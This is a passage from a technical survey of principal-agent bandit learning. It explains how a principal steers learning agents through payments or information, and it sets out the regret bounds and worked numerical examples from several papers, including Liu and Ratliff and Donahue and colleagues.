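Unlike the agents discussed so far, customers who get a discount may not keep their rewards and incentives apart. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which discounts and coupons raised customers' ratings. It models an online shop that wants its customers to find the best product, while each new customer picks the one with the best ratings so far. The shop pays some customers to try other products. Unlike in the hidden-rewards setting, the customers report their rewards, but a payment of x inflates the report by up to l times x, which the paper calls reward drift. The danger is that a product with inflated ratings stays popular after the discounts end.

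They prove that the shop can avoid this if it chooses products by UCB. The customers' regret against always buying the best product then grows only with log T, and so does the total the shop pays.

UCB adds a bonus to each product's average rating, and the bonus shrinks as ratings accumulate. The shop recommends a product with a lower average rating only if a larger bonus makes up the difference, so the payment never exceeds that product's bonus. After n ratings the bonus is √(2 log t / n), so the inflation in the product's average rating shrinks at the same rate as the ordinary uncertainty about the product. But the main term of the regret bound grows with (l + 1)², and that of the payment bound with l + 1. If reports rise by the full amount of the payment, so that l = 1, the main term is four times as large as without drift for regret and twice as large for payment.

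*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to infinitely many products, where similar products have similar rewards. If d numbers describe each product, regret and payments are both of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, which is T^(2/3) when d = 1.

These results rely on payments that fade, because the shop and its customers want the same thing in the end. In the three-arm example, however, the principal has to pay for arm 2 in every round. If the agent credited the payment to the arm, with l = 1, the price would settle at 0.05 instead of 0.1. The agent would rate arm 2 at 0.55, although the arm is worth only 0.5. Including the payment, the agent would earn 0.55 a round, less than the 0.6 it could get from arm 1 alone.

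### Steering with information instead of money

A principal that knows more than the agent can also influence the agent by choosing what to tell it. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) studies a stream of newcomers who each make one choice after receiving a private message. In its main example, each arm has a fixed but unknown reward. Arm 1's reward is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and arm 2's is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise.

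Arm 1 has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4, so the first newcomer plays it and the principal sees what it is worth. The principal can then advise the second newcomer to play arm 2 whenever arm 1 turned out to be worth less than 0.8. This newcomer can infer only that arm 1 is worth between 0 and 0.8, which averages 0.4, the same as arm 2, so it has no reason to refuse. If arm 1 was worth more than 0.8, the principal gives the same advice to the third newcomer instead. The third newcomer follows it because it would also get this advice if the second had found that arm 2 is worth 1, which is more likely than arm 1 being worth more than 0.8. After three rounds the principal knows what both arms are worth and has paid nothing.

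The method fails if every newcomer has an even chance of privately learning the earlier results. A newcomer who knows that arm 1 is worth 0.6 will not try arm 2, and the principal cannot tell who knows. Chakarov and colleagues show that whenever arm 1 is worth more than 0.4, the only advice that all newcomers would follow is to play arm 1. The principal then never discovers whether arm 2 is better, and its regret grows linearly. They prove that the principal can still achieve sublinear regret in this example by sending messages other than direct advice, but they also find cases where no messages can achieve it.

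In the hidden-rewards setting, the principal has little information to reveal, because the agent knows more about its own rewards than the principal does, but the principal can still influence the agent with payments.

### What the agent gains or loses

Dogan and colleagues, like Liu and Ratliff, prove bounds only on the principal's regret. Proposition 8 limits how often the agent makes mistakes but not how much reward it loses from them. Adding up the error rates gives about √T mistakes over the game, up to logarithmic factors, so the agent's total reward falls short of what the best responses to the same offers would earn by at most that order. Mistakes caused by random offers add very little to this shortfall, because the agent confuses only arms that the offers have made nearly equal in value.

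This comparison takes the offers as given, so it cannot show whether the agent would have been better off without the principal. Payments can help or harm the agent. In the two-arm example above, they raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.7, but in Liu and Ratliff's example, a payment for the worse arm leads the agent to keep choosing that arm for the rest of the game. Finding out which outcome is more common would require running the same learning rule with and without the principal's offers, which neither paper does. Research on incentivised exploration does measure the agents' rewards, but in that research the principal aims to maximise them.

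## How can the principal learn quickly from an agent that acts on its own estimates?

Dogan and colleagues have the principal estimate one fixed set of average rewards from all the agent's past choices, and their regret bound is of order T^(11/12). Liu and Ratliff get much lower regret rates. Their principal repeatedly searches for each arm's price as it changes, and pays the agent to sample every arm often enough that these changes shrink over time.

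### Two kinds of learning agent

Liu and Ratliff study both a greedy learning agent and an exploratory one. The exploratory agent can depart from the arm with the highest estimate plus incentive and choose another in any way. The limit on how often it does so falls roughly as 1/√t. This limit has the same form as the one Dogan and colleagues place on their agent's mistakes, with a constant, c₀, that the principal knows. In the remaining rounds, Dogan and colleagues' agent plays the arm that is truly best for it given the offers, whereas Liu and Ratliff's agent plays the arm that looks best, which may be the wrong one.

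Because the principal pays only for the arm that the agent plays, it can search for a price cheaply by making low offers.

### Phases of growing length

The algorithm for the greedy agent divides the game into phases. The principal keeps a list of candidates, the arms that could still have the highest combined reward for the two sides, and drops arms from the list as it learns. In each phase it goes through four steps:

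1. It pays the agent to replay each dropped arm a moderate number of times.
2. It searches for the current price of each candidate.
3. It pays the agent to play each candidate many times in a row, at the price it has found plus a margin.
4. It tests each candidate once and drops those that fail.

In phase m, step 3 takes 32 × 4^m × log(4KT²) rounds per candidate, so each phase is about four times as long as the one before. With three arms and a million rounds, each arm gets 3,855 plays in the first phase and 15,419 in the second.

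Phases that grow longer suit an agent whose estimates change quickly at first and slowly later. The principal uses each early price only briefly because it soon goes out of date, but later prices hardly change, so the result of a single search can be used for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The number of phases grows only with log T, so the total loss from searching stays small.

In the first phase, the principal has no reliable price, so it offers slightly more than 1 for each arm in turn. The agent's estimates all lie between 0 and 1, so it accepts every time. This is expensive, but it gives the agent thousands of samples of each arm, which largely remove the effect of unlucky early samples.

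### Searching for a price that moves

The principal starts by repeatedly halving the range of possible payments, as it would with a fully informed agent. But each time the agent refuses an offer, it gets a new reward from a rival arm, and an unusually high reward can raise the payment the agent requires above the whole range.

Liu and Ratliff add an "asymmetric check". Whenever the agent refuses an offer, the principal immediately repeats the last offer it accepted. If the agent accepts again, the price is still within range and the search continues. If the agent refuses, the price has left that range and the search stops.

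The following search uses arms 1 and 2 of the earlier example and a horizon of 1,000 rounds. Of the agent's 20 plays of arm 1, 12 gave it a reward of 1 and the rest gave nothing, so it rates the arm at 0.60. To keep the arithmetic simple, arm 2 always gives 0.5, and the agent has played it 50 times. The price of arm 2 therefore starts at 0.10.

| Round | Offer for arm 2 | True price at that moment | Agent plays | Range after the round |
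|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.100 | arm 2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.100 | arm 2 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.100 | arm 2 | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.100 | arm 1, reward 1 | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 5 (check) | 0.125 | 0.119 | arm 2 | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.094 | 0.119 | arm 1, reward 1 | 0.094 to 0.125 |
| 7 (check) | 0.125 | 0.136 | arm 1 | search stops |

The lucky reward in round 4 raises the price to 0.119, which is still within range, so the check in round 5 succeeds. The next lucky reward raises the price to 0.136. Without a check, the principal would then offer 0.109, 0.117 and 0.121, and would settle on a price of at most 0.125, which the agent would refuse unless its estimate of arm 1 happened to fall again.

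When the check fails, the principal takes the last successful offer and adds an allowance for what may have happened since. The allowance is 1/T, plus 1 divided by the number of plays of the target arm, plus 2 divided by the number of plays of the least-played arm. Here that gives

0.125 + 1/1,000 + 1/54 + 2/22 = 0.235.

This is almost 0.1 too high, because the agent has so little data that one reward can still change its estimates a lot. Once the agent has played each arm 3,855 times, the same allowance is less than 0.002.

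The check removes a logarithmic factor from the regret bound by limiting the allowance for lucky rewards to two rewards. Without it, the principal would always have to add enough to cover a lucky reward after every refusal. A search can include about log₂T refusals, so the allowance would have to be larger by a factor of that order.

The principal doesn't check after an acceptance, because missing a fall in the price does much less harm than missing a rise. If the target arm happens to give high rewards during the search, its price falls and the principal pays slightly too much. If the principal misses a rise, the agent may refuse the offer for a whole phase.

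### A margin that lasts for the phase

A search finds the incentive needed in one particular round, but the principal wants to use it for thousands of rounds. During those rounds the agent keeps collecting rewards from the candidates, so its estimates of them keep changing. If every candidate's estimate stays within C of the truth, each estimate can change by at most 2C during the phase, and the difference between two of them by at most 4C. Liu and Ratliff therefore add 4C to the incentive, plus a small amount to account for the reward that the agent collects in the last round of the search.

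For the phase lengths above, 4C is exactly 1/2^m, which is 0.25 in the second phase and 0.125 in the third. With high probability, in every round of step 3 the agent then plays the arm the principal is paying for. This margin shrinks much faster than the one in Dogan and colleagues' policy.

### Why the principal keeps paying for arms it has dropped

Standard elimination algorithms for bandits never return to an arm once they have dropped it. That would be a mistake here, because the price of arm 2 depends on the agent's estimate of its favourite arm, which the principal may have dropped. In the three-arm example, the agent's favourite is arm 1, which has the lowest combined reward.

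If the agent has played arm 1 only a few hundred times when the principal drops it, each lucky reward from arm 1 in a later search can still shift the price of arm 2 by a few thousandths. The search's allowance can't shrink below that level, so the principal overpays by a fixed amount per round and its regret grows in proportion to T.

The principal can solve this by paying the agent to replay dropped arms in every phase. Suppose the principal buys N replays of a dropped arm in a phase of L rounds. Its loss from the replays is of order N, and its loss from the remaining imprecision, which is about 1/N per round, is about L/N over the phase. The total loss is smallest when N is about √L, where it is also of order √L. The algorithm uses this many replays, up to a factor for the number of arms on each list.

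### Letting the agent do the comparison

To decide which candidate arms to drop, the principal needs to compare their combined rewards, but it knows only its own part of each sum. In Liu and Ratliff's method, the principal offers the agent an incentive for each arm equal to the principal's own estimated reward. The agent adds its own estimate and picks the arm with the highest total. Its choice reveals which arm has the highest combined estimate without revealing any of the agent's individual estimates.

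To test an arm, the principal offers the agent 1 plus its own estimate for each candidate arm, and nothing for dropped arms. The extra 1 ensures that the agent chooses a candidate. The principal adds a bonus of 1.5/2^m to the offer for the arm under test, and drops that arm if the agent still prefers another.

In the three-arm example, the bonus is 0.1875 at the end of the third phase. The table shows the agent's estimate plus the offer for each arm at that point, assuming all estimates are accurate.

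| Arm under test | Total for arm 1 | Total for arm 2 | Total for arm 3 | Agent plays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 2.00 | 1.90 | arm 2 | principal drops arm 1 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 2.19 | 1.90 | arm 2 | arm 2 stays |
| 3 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.09 | arm 3 | arm 3 stays |

The bonus keeps the principal from dropping the best arm because of errors in the estimates. By the time of the test, the errors in the four relevant estimates add up to at most 0.5/2^m with high probability, so the principal drops an arm only if its combined reward is at least 1/2^m below the best. The principal pays more than 1 in each test round, but needs only one such round per candidate in each phase.

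A principal that can offer an incentive for only one arm at a time can use the search results instead. It subtracts each candidate arm's price from the reward it estimates for that arm, then compares the differences. Liu and Ratliff show that the regret bound keeps the same order.

### What this costs over a million rounds

The regret bound for the greedy agent is of order √(KT log(KT)), plus a smaller term of order K log²T. No algorithm can do much better, because even a principal that knew every price would still have to find the arm with the highest combined reward, which is an ordinary bandit problem with unavoidable regret of order √(KT). So the worst-case rate with a greedy agent is no worse than with a fully informed one, apart from logarithmic factors.

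Liu and Ratliff's algorithm can't reach the log T regret that is possible with a fully informed agent, even when one arm is clearly better than the rest, because its replays never stop. Whether another algorithm could reach it is an open question.

The constants are large enough to matter. The next table shows what the algorithm's formulas give for the three-arm example with a million rounds, assuming all averages are close to their true values. An oracle would earn 0.4 per round.

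| Phase | Candidates | Plays per candidate | Payment above the minimum | Loss compared with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3,855 | 0.6 to 1 | 11,200 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 15,419 | 0.26 | 18,200 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 61,677 | 0.13 | 48,700 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 246,708 | 0.065 | 57,400 |
| 5 (unfinished) | 2 | about 263,000 | 0.034 | 9,700 |

The total loss is about 145,000, of which roughly 87,000 comes from paying more than the minimum. The principal keeps about 255,000, compared with 400,000 for the oracle and 100,000, from arm 1, for a principal that never pays. In this example, learning the prices leaves the principal much better off than never paying, though the loss is still about 20 times √(KT log(KT)).

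### When the agent also explores

An exploratory agent sometimes ignores the principal's offers, and the principal can't tell this apart from an ordinary refusal. A single exploratory play can make the principal search the wrong half of a range or drop the best arm. Liu and Ratliff repeat almost every step to guard against such errors.

In later phases, each search has at least an even chance of containing no exploration, so if the principal runs a few dozen searches for the same arm, at least one will almost certainly contain none. In a game of a billion rounds, the algorithm runs about 51 searches for each candidate arm in each phase.

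The principal doesn't know which search was clean, so it tries the results in ascending order. This way, it never has to pay more than the clean search's result. Suppose, leaving margins aside, that three searches put the price of arm 2 at 0.05, 0.12 and 0.40 when the true price is 0.10. The principal offers 0.05 first, and the agent keeps refusing. Once there are more refusals than exploration could plausibly explain, the principal moves up to 0.12. The agent now accepts except when it explores, so the principal stays there. If the principal had started at 0.40, the agent would have accepted, and the principal wouldn't have learned that it was overpaying.

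The principal also repeats each elimination test and takes the median result. In a game of a billion rounds, it repeats the test about 218 times per candidate. By that stage, the agent explores in at most a quarter of the rounds, so its non-exploratory choices almost certainly form the majority.

The resulting regret bound is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithms. The exponent of T rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because the agent's estimates of dropped arms can change more. A greedy agent's estimates of these arms change only during searches, by about 1/N per reward after N plays, because the rest of the time it plays the candidate it is being paid for. An exploratory agent may play a dropped arm at any time, so over a long phase its estimate of that arm can change by the full statistical error of about 1/√N. The principal has to include this in its margin, which makes its loss in a phase of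 L rounds of order N + L/√N. This loss is smallest when N is about L^(2/3), so a phase of a million rounds calls for about 10,000 replays, compared with 1,000 with a greedy agent.

Nobody has shown that this extra loss is necessary. The best known lower bound is still of order √(KT). Liu and Ratliff leave open whether a better algorithm could match it, and what happens if the agent's exploration decreases at a different rate.

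For the exploratory agent, the bound describes only extremely long games. With three arms, c₀ = 1 and a horizon of a billion rounds, the phase-length formula gives a first phase that lasts more than half the game. Throughout that phase, the principal pays slightly more than 1 per play, which is more than any arm can bring it on average.

### The rates compared

Liu and Ratliff prove two further bounds. One is for the setting of Dogan and colleagues, where the agent explores but otherwise plays its truly best arm. Prices in this setting don't change, so the principal needs no replays and no margin for drift. Repeated searches, ascending trials and median votes are enough to reduce regret from T^(11/12) to order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

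This improvement depends on taking the assumption about the agent literally. The new algorithm offers at most 2/T more than the minimum incentive, which leaves the agent almost indifferent, so a real learner with slightly wrong estimates would often refuse. Dogan and colleagues proved that an exploratory learner can meet their assumption, but Liu and Ratliff themselves object that the proof requires both sides to use particular algorithms with particular settings. For an agent that acts on its own estimates, the relevant rate is T^(2/3), which is still far better than T^(11/12).

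The other bound is for linear rewards, where d numbers describe each arm and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The agent is greedy and estimates its weights by least squares, the usual method for fitting a line to data. The principal keeps track of which weights the agent might have. It picks two arms whose difference in value is especially uncertain and offers enough for both that the agent must choose one. The choice shows which side of a dividing line the agent's current weights are on.

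If the agent were fully informed, the principal could rule out all the weights on the other side of the line. A learning agent's weights keep changing, so this could exclude the true weights or even leave none. The principal therefore cuts slightly beyond the line, keeping a strip on the far side. Regret is of order d^(4/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithms, and depends only logarithmically on the number of arms. Liu and Ratliff point out that T^(2/3) bounds for linear bandits typically grow as d^(1/3), and they attribute the extra factor of d to the principal's caution in cutting.

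The table leaves out logarithms. Its last column shows how many times longer the game must last to halve the bound on the average loss per round.

| Agent | Regret bound | Lower bound | Factor for halving the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | √(KT) | √(KT) | 4 |
| Exploratory, otherwise acts on its estimates | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) | √(KT) | 8 |
| Exploratory, otherwise plays its truly best arm | √(KT) | √(KT) | 4 |
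| Greedy, linear rewards | d^(4/3) T^(2/3) | √(dT) | 8 |

### What counts as regret

These bounds don't all measure the same thing. The main benchmark that Liu and Ratliff use moves with the agent's current estimates:

benchmark in round t = highest value, over all arms a, of [θₐ − (agent's highest current estimate − its current estimate of a)].

An appendix gives two alternative definitions of the principal's regret that use the agent's true averages instead. The first counts only the arm played. The second, from Dogan and colleagues, also counts refused offers, so regret under it is never lower than under the first.

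The moving benchmark is the only one that doesn't count the loss from an agent's lasting misjudgement, such as the 0.2 that the principal overpays each round when the agent rates arm 1 at 0.8.

Liu and Ratliff write that their algorithms achieve the same bounds against true averages, but they justify this by treating the agent's rewards as constant and equal to their averages, which makes the agent fully informed. A rough calculation suggests that the √T rate can fail for a greedy agent that has to learn its average rewards.

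Suppose two arms are worth 0.6 each to the agent, more than any other arm, and the principal drops both early because it earns very little from them. The principal then has the agent replay each of them about √T times, which leaves the agent's estimates off by about T^(−1/4). The price of every other arm depends on the higher of these two estimates, which tends to exceed the true value of 0.6. The principal therefore overpays by about T^(−1/4) a round on average, or T^(3/4) over the game. This loss counts under the true-average benchmark but not under the moving one.

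The choice of benchmark matters less for the exploratory agent. The principal has it replay every dropped arm about T^(2/3) times, which brings the agent's estimates within about T^(−1/3) of the truth, so any lasting misjudgement adds at most order T^(2/3) to the regret. Liu and Ratliff also state a T^(2/3) bound under Dogan and colleagues' stricter definition.

### Learning the payoffs of agents with no regret

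All these algorithms rely on the principal knowing how the agent turns its estimates into choices. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, assume only that the agent uses some no-regret algorithm, so that after T rounds it falls short of its best fixed action by at most C√T in total. This covers many standard learning rules, but it excludes the greedy agent, which can get stuck on a bad arm for the whole game. The principal also has a different aim, which is to find out how much each action is worth to the agent, to within ε. Its own rewards don't matter at first.

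In this model, the agent chooses without seeing the current payments and learns about them from what it earns. A simple price search fails because a no-regret guarantee applies only to the agent's total earnings. Suppose two actions are worth the same to the agent, and the principal pays 1 for action A in each of 100 rounds and then 1 for action B in each of the next 100. An agent that always picks the paid action collects 200 in payments, while it would have collected 100 by sticking to either one. The agent is now 100 ahead of its benchmark, so it could choose badly for the next 100 rounds and still satisfy the guarantee. Its choices in those rounds may therefore reveal nothing.

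Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the principal play against the agent. The principal offers a payment for every action, keeping each payment between 0 and 2 and their average at 1. After each round, it lowers the payments for actions the agent just played and raises the others. The agent tries to maximise its reward plus payment, while the principal's adjustments push that total down. The two are in equilibrium only when every action gives the agent the same reward plus payment.

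For the agent in the three-arm example, the balancing payments are 0.83, 0.93 and 1.23, which bring every arm to a total of 1.43. The payments for arms 2 and 3 are 0.1 and 0.4 higher than arm 1's, which are exactly the minimum incentives. The payments in single rounds may keep swinging, but their averages over the game approach the balancing values. The principal doesn't need to know the agent's rewards to adjust the payments, because the adjustments depend only on what the agent played.

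With m actions, the method needs a number of rounds of order (m³ + C²m²)/ε². The factor 1/ε² is unavoidable because an agent that may lose C√T in total could act throughout the game as if an action were worth slightly more than it is. The principal can rule this out only once C/√T is smaller than about 2ε, which takes at least C²/(4ε²) rounds, or 2,500 for C = 1 and ε = 0.01. With a fully informed agent, seven offers per action would give the same precision. Zhang and colleagues also show that the smallest total payment needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a more precise estimate also costs more money.

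Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, return to binary search. They assume that the principal can label each stretch of rounds with a context, and that the agent keeps a separate learning record for each context. A new context starts a new record, so any lead the agent built up earlier no longer matters.

Within each context, the principal holds one payment fixed for many rounds and counts how often the agent plays the target action. If the agent plays it at least three quarters of the time, the payment is high enough, give or take a small error. If the agent plays it at most a quarter of the time, the payment is too low. A result in between is inconclusive, but it can occur only when the payment is close to the true price. The principal therefore tests two payments, one on each side of the midpoint of its range, far enough apart that at least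 one test must be conclusive.

For arm 2, with a true price of 0.10 and C = 1, the principal first tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for 256 rounds each. The agent mostly accepts both, so the price is at most 0.33, which is 0.25 plus an error allowance of 0.08. The principal then tests 0.083 and 0.25 for 2,304 rounds each. The test at 0.083 may be inconclusive, but the test at 0.25 lowers the upper limit to 0.28. Each step cuts the range by at least a sixth.

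Since the tests get longer as the range narrows, the last few take up most of the rounds, and the total is of order mC²/ε². This total grows in proportion to the number of actions, while Zhang and colleagues' bound for a fixed C grows with the cube of that number. But for C = 1 and ε = 0.01, a single test near the end can take about 2.5 million rounds. The approach also requires an agent that starts afresh in each context, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method for a single agent needs no contexts.

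Both papers extend their methods to games with several agents, where each agent's payoff depends on what the others do. To learn one agent's payoffs, the principal pays the others enough to keep them to chosen actions, and it repeats this for every combination of actions. The number of rounds is again of order 1/ε², but it also grows with the number of combinations. Yorulmaz and Başar reduce this growth from at least the fourth power of the number of combinations to direct proportion. They also cover games with several stages, in which the principal sees only the outcome of each play.

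Once the principal knows the payoffs, it can use them to steer the agents. Zhang and colleagues count both the principal's rewards and its payments, and show that its average result comes within order T^(−1/4) of the best it can guarantee against no-regret agents, a total shortfall of order T^(3/4). In Yorulmaz and Başar's method, the principal steers the agents towards an equilibrium, where no agent gains by deviating alone, and its average payment falls towards zero at a rate of T^(−1/8). Such a method can't keep a single agent on an arm it doesn't prefer. In the three-arm example, the only equilibrium without payments is arm 1, so the principal must keep paying for arm 2 however much it has learned.

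## What can two learners achieve when no money changes hands?

A principal that cannot pay the agent can still influence it by acting first, because the agent's rewards depend on what both of them do. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, study this situation as a "decentralised Stackelberg game", with the principal as leader and the agent as follower. Each round has three steps:

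1. The principal chooses an action.
2. The agent sees that action and chooses a response.
3. Each side receives its own random reward and observes nothing of the other's. The average of each reward depends on both choices.

The averages lie between 0 and 1, and the noise around them has a standard deviation of 1. In the harder version of the game, the principal doesn't see the agent's response either.

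A person trying out prompts on a chatbot is a principal in this sense, and the chatbot, which adapts its replies to that person, is the agent. When a recommender system offers films, the system is the principal, and the agent is the user, who picks one while still learning what they like. The human can be on either side, so Donahue and colleagues measure regret for both the principal and the agent, whereas the bounds in the previous sections cover only the principal's regret.

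### Why the Stackelberg values are out of reach

An obvious benchmark for each side is its payoff in the Stackelberg equilibrium, where the agent plays its best response and the principal earns its Stackelberg value. Donahue and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 shows that, whatever algorithms the two sides use, there is a game in which at least one of them has linear regret against this benchmark.

The proof uses two games that differ in one number. In both, the principal chooses A or B, and the agent responds with X or Y. The parameter δ is very small.

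| Action and response | Principal's average, both games | Agent's average, game 1 | Agent's average, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, X | 0.6 | δ | δ |
| A, Y | 0.2 | 0 | 2δ |
| B, X | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In game 1, the agent's best response to A is X, so the principal prefers A. In equilibrium, the principal gets 0.6 and the agent gets δ. In game 2, the agent's best response to A is Y, which would leave the principal with 0.2, so the principal prefers B. In equilibrium, the principal gets 0.5 and the agent gets 0.6.

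Suppose the game lasts a million rounds and δ is 0.0001. The learners can tell the two games apart only by playing A and Y and looking at the agent's rewards, which average 0 in one game and 0.0002 in the other. Even if they played A and Y in every round, the agent's estimate would have a standard error of 0.001, five times the difference it needs to detect. The learners will therefore behave almost the same way in both games.

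If they play A and X in more than half the rounds, the agent loses almost 0.6 in each of those rounds when the game is game 2. If they play A and X in half the rounds or fewer, the principal loses at least 0.1 in at least half the rounds when the game is game 1. Let p₁ be the probability that A and X make up at most half the rounds in game 1, and p₂ the probability that they make up more than half in game 2. A standard result on telling two random processes apart gives

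p₁ + p₂ ≥ ½ × exp(−2δ²T).

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.49. The principal's regret in game 1 and the agent's regret in game 2 then add up to at least 0.1 × 500,000 × 0.49, or about 24,500, so at least one of them is at least 12,000. The same argument works for longer games if δ shrinks like 1/√T, and the loss is then always the same fraction of T.

Better communication between the learners wouldn't help, because the proof covers even a single learner that controls both sides and sees both rewards. Such a learner can achieve sublinear regret for either side by running an ordinary bandit algorithm on that side's rewards, but it can't guarantee sublinear regret for both.

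In game 2, the agent directly loses only a tiny amount, δ, by responding to A with X instead of Y. It loses much more because the principal has no reason to switch to B as long as the agent responds to A with X. This is the near-indifference problem again, but here the principal can't settle the agent's choice by paying slightly more than δ.

The theorem is about the worst game for a given number of rounds. If δ were fixed at 0.0001, the learners could tell which game they were in after several hundred million rounds. But for any number of rounds, there are other games in which the decisive difference is too small to detect.

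### A benchmark that tolerates small errors

Donahue and colleagues respond by lowering the benchmark. Their γ-tolerant benchmark allows for the fact that the other side may be slightly wrong, by some amount ε of at most γ. For the principal, it is

smallest value, over all ε up to γ, of [reward the principal can guarantee itself if the agent may choose any response within ε of its best + ε].

The guaranteed reward is what the cautious leader in Gan and colleagues' model would earn. The added ε grows with the size of the errors the agent is assumed to make, which limits how far the benchmark can fall.

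For the agent, the benchmark allows for uncertainty about which action the principal will take. An action is plausible if some response within ε of the agent's best would give the principal at least its guaranteed reward minus ε. The agent's benchmark is then

smallest value, over all ε up to γ, of [agent's reward from its best response to the plausible action that is worst for it + ε].

In game 1, when ε is below δ, X is the agent's only acceptable response to A, so the principal can guarantee 0.6 by playing A. Once ε reaches δ, the agent may also respond with Y, so A guarantees only 0.2. The principal's best guarantee is then 0.5, from action B, and its benchmark is 0.5 + δ.

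In game 2, the same ε makes A a plausible choice for the principal, because the agent might respond with X, which would give the principal 0.6. The agent can earn at most 2δ after A, so the agent's benchmark is 3δ.

| Benchmark, with δ = 0.0001 | Principal, game 1 | Agent, game 1 | Principal, game 2 | Agent, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| γ-tolerant | 0.5001 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

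The learners no longer need to know which game they are in. If they always play B and X, they earn 0.5 and 0.6 in both games, and the principal falls short by at most 0.0001 a round.

The drawback of the tolerant benchmark is that it gives the agent very little protection. If the two sides always play A and X in game 2, the agent earns 0.0001 a round instead of the 0.6 it would get in equilibrium, yet its regret against the benchmark is only 200 over a million rounds.

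The cap γ has to be small, or learners can meet the benchmark even while making errors they could easily avoid. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 0.05 lowers the agent's benchmark from 0.2 to 0.15. The lower benchmark is too lenient for a long game, because learners can detect a difference of 0.05 after several thousand plays.

### Why exploring at the same time can fail

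Even against the tolerant benchmark, two standard learning algorithms can both have linear regret. Donahue and colleagues show this for explore-then-commit, which tries every option equally often and then sticks with the one that had the highest average reward. The agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each of the principal's actions. Their Proposition 4.3 uses the following game.

| Action and response | Principal's average | Agent's average |
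|---|---|---|
| A, X | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A, Y | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, X | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B, Y | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two sides have no conflict of interest here, since the agent's average is always 0.2 below the principal's. Both do best with A and X, and there are no near-ties. For any γ below 0.1, the tolerant benchmarks are the Stackelberg values, 0.6 for the principal and 0.4 for the agent.

Suppose the principal finishes exploring before the agent does. While the agent is still alternating between X and Y, action A earns the principal an average of 0.4 and B earns 0.45, so the principal is likely to commit to B. By the time the agent discovers that X is its best response, the principal has stopped learning. The principal then earns 0.5 and the agent 0.3, so each loses 0.1 in every remaining round.

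The principal has at least a one in four chance of making this mistake, however briefly it explores. As long as the agent is still exploring, more data makes the mistake more likely, because the principal's averages become accurate for an agent that is still experimenting. If the principal tries each action 10,000 times in that period, it chooses B with probability above 99.9%.

### Waiting for the agent to settle

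The principal can avoid this problem by starting to learn later. In Donahue and colleagues' ExploreThenUCB algorithm, the principal first plays each action a fixed number of times, E, so that the agent can learn how to respond to it. The principal then discards these observations and starts a UCB algorithm. In the last example, the agent would have settled on X by then, and the principal's new averages would approach 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B.

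Choosing E involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of replays in Liu and Ratliff's algorithm for exploratory agents. Waiting can reduce total reward by up to E rounds' worth per action, and afterwards each side can still fall short of its benchmark by about 1/√E per round. The total loss is again smallest when E is about T^(2/3), or about 10,000 plays of each action in a game of a million rounds.

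With M actions for the principal and K responses for the agent, both sides' regret is at most of order (MK log T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). This bound requires that once the agent has seen an action E times, its responses to that action stay close to the best one with high probability. Explore-then-commit and algorithms that permanently drop poor responses can meet this condition. Donahue and colleagues don't expect UCB to meet it, because UCB limits the total loss but not the error in any single late round.

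An agent that meets the condition may still switch between responses that are nearly equally good for it but may differ greatly in value to the principal. So the principal keeps running UCB instead of committing to one action. If the agent's response changes and an action starts to yield less, the principal's average reward for that action falls and the principal tries another.

No pair of algorithms can improve on the exponent 2/3 in general. The proof again uses two games that are hard to tell apart. Action B gives the principal 0.5 and the agent 3δ, whatever the agent does. If the agent responds to action A with X, the principal gets 0.5 + δ and the agent gets δ. If the agent responds with Y, the principal gets 0, and the agent gets 0 in one game and 2δ in the other.

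For a million rounds, δ is about 0.01. The tolerant benchmarks are 0.51 for the principal and 0.01 for the agent in the first game, and 0.5 and 0.03 in the second. To find out which game they are in, the learners need about 1/δ² = 10,000 plays of A and Y, and the principal loses about 0.5 on each. If they don't find out, one side falls short of its benchmark by an average of more than 0.006 a round in one of the games, however they mix their actions. Either way, the total loss is in the thousands, on the order of T^(2/3).

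A single bandit learner avoids this loss because it can quickly give up on bad arms and needs precise estimates only of good ones. Here the learners must precisely estimate a combination that is bad for both, because the agent's slight preference between X and Y determines which action is right for the principal.

The lower bound is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so it leaves open whether regret must grow with the number of the principal's actions. The upper bound rises to order T^(4/5) under a stricter benchmark, where the term added for errors is √ε instead of ε.

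### Two ways to reach √T

Donahue and colleagues find two conditions under which both sides can achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. One limits how differently the same change can affect the two sides' payoffs. Switching from one combination of action and response to another changes the principal's average payoff by one amount and the agent's by another. L is the largest ratio between these two amounts, in either direction, over all such switches.

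In the first pair of games, switching from X to Y after action A lowers the principal's reward by 0.4 but changes the agent's by only 0.0001, so L is 4,000. L is 1 in the explore-then-commit example, and it would also be 1 if every gain for one side were an equal loss for the other. L can therefore be small even when the two sides want different things, as long as differences that are large for one side are also large for the other.

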